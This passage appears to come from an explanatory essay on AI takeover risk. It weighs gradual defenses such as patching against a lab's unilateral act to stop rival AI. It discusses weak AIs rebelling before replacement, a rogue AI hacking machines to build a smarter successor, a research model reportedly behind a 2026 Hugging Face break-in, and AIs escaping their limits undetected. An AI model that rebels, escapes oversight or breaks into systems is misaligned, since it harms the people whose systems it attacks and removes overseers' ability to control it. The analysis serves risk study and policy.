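| Karnofsky | Kept up by careful actors together | Fast once AI is safe enough to use | Local failures, if careful actors can contain them |

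### What a short lead and zero tolerance do to gradual defense

A two-year lead would be long enough for most patches. If a fix is ready on the first day, the share of unpatched systems halves every 100 days, and no systems stay permanently unpatched, under 1% would still be unprotected after two years, compared with 29% after six months. But nobody has a finished defense against a rogue superhuman AI. If preparing one takes two years, deployment would only begin as a two-year lead ends.

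The need to stop every dangerous system is harder to overcome, because small risks add up. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system, and defenses stop 99% of such systems. The chance that at least one gets through in ten years is about 5%. If the technology spreads to 50 such developers, the chance rises to 39%. To bring it back to 5%, defenses would have to stop 99.9% of dangerous systems.

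Early attempts at rebellion by weak AIs would improve the odds for gradual defense. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of success. Defenders might then face attackers they can beat and learn from. Yudkowsky would answer that beating a weak system is little evidence that defenders can beat a strong one. The disagreement is largely about how much defenses that work against AIs at one level of ability still help against AIs at the next.

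### Why this doesn't justify acting alone

Even if gradual defense looks likely to fail, a unilateral act may be worse. It also takes time to prepare, since somebody must first build an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else and learn to control it. That AI then has to work on the first try. Yudkowsky would accept an AI with a somewhat less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, so even a supporter of the argument expects the attempt to be very dangerous.

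Suppose an act has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and waiting has a 5% chance each year. Waiting would take about ten years to reach the same total risk, and a treaty or better safety methods might arrive sooner. If the yearly chance is 30% instead, the total risk of waiting passes 40% in the second year. Nobody knows which yearly figure is closer to the truth, and a laboratory that wants to act has an incentive to believe the higher one.

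Several laboratories might face the same decision. If five each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must act, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%.

The act would also need almost complete coverage. If it destroyed 95% of the world's GPUs, the owners of the rest could continue, and factories could make more. Preventing this would require lasting control over other countries, which no company has the right to exercise and which nuclear-armed states might resist by force. Critch accepts that humanity may need a way to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning it. Governments acting together would have a better claim to that power.

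Yudkowsky does not rule out cooperation either. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he expects some leaders of top labs to prefer coordination to destroying the world. He is more pessimistic about what happens once the technology spreads further, but still thinks an extra year is worth having.

### How far does the evidence from patching carry over?

Part of it carries over directly, because a rogue AI might begin with ordinary break-ins. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems includes one that gets onto the internet and builds a smarter successor on the machines it can hack. An OpenAI research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Patching would leave a rogue AI with fewer machines it could break into.

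Patching records also show how long people take to adopt a defense that is free, tested and available. A defense that needs new hardware, new laws and agreement between rival states will usually take longer. People can act faster in an emergency. After WannaCry, English general practices repaired most of their infected computers within days, but the damage had already happened and they already had a working fix.

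The half-lives do not apply to attacks by a highly capable AI. A patch removes a known flaw, but such an AI could look for another way in, persuade people to help it, or attack through something other than software. Human criminals, such as the PaperCut attacker, have also left many break-ins unused, probably because they lacked the time or skill to follow them up, and an autonomous system might not have that limit.

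Patching data are therefore better evidence that a planned defense is too slow than that a fast one would be enough. To show that a fast defense would be enough, developers would need records of AI systems that escaped their limits or tried to, showing how long each went unnoticed, how long it took to stop, and whether the same defense still worked on the next, stronger model.
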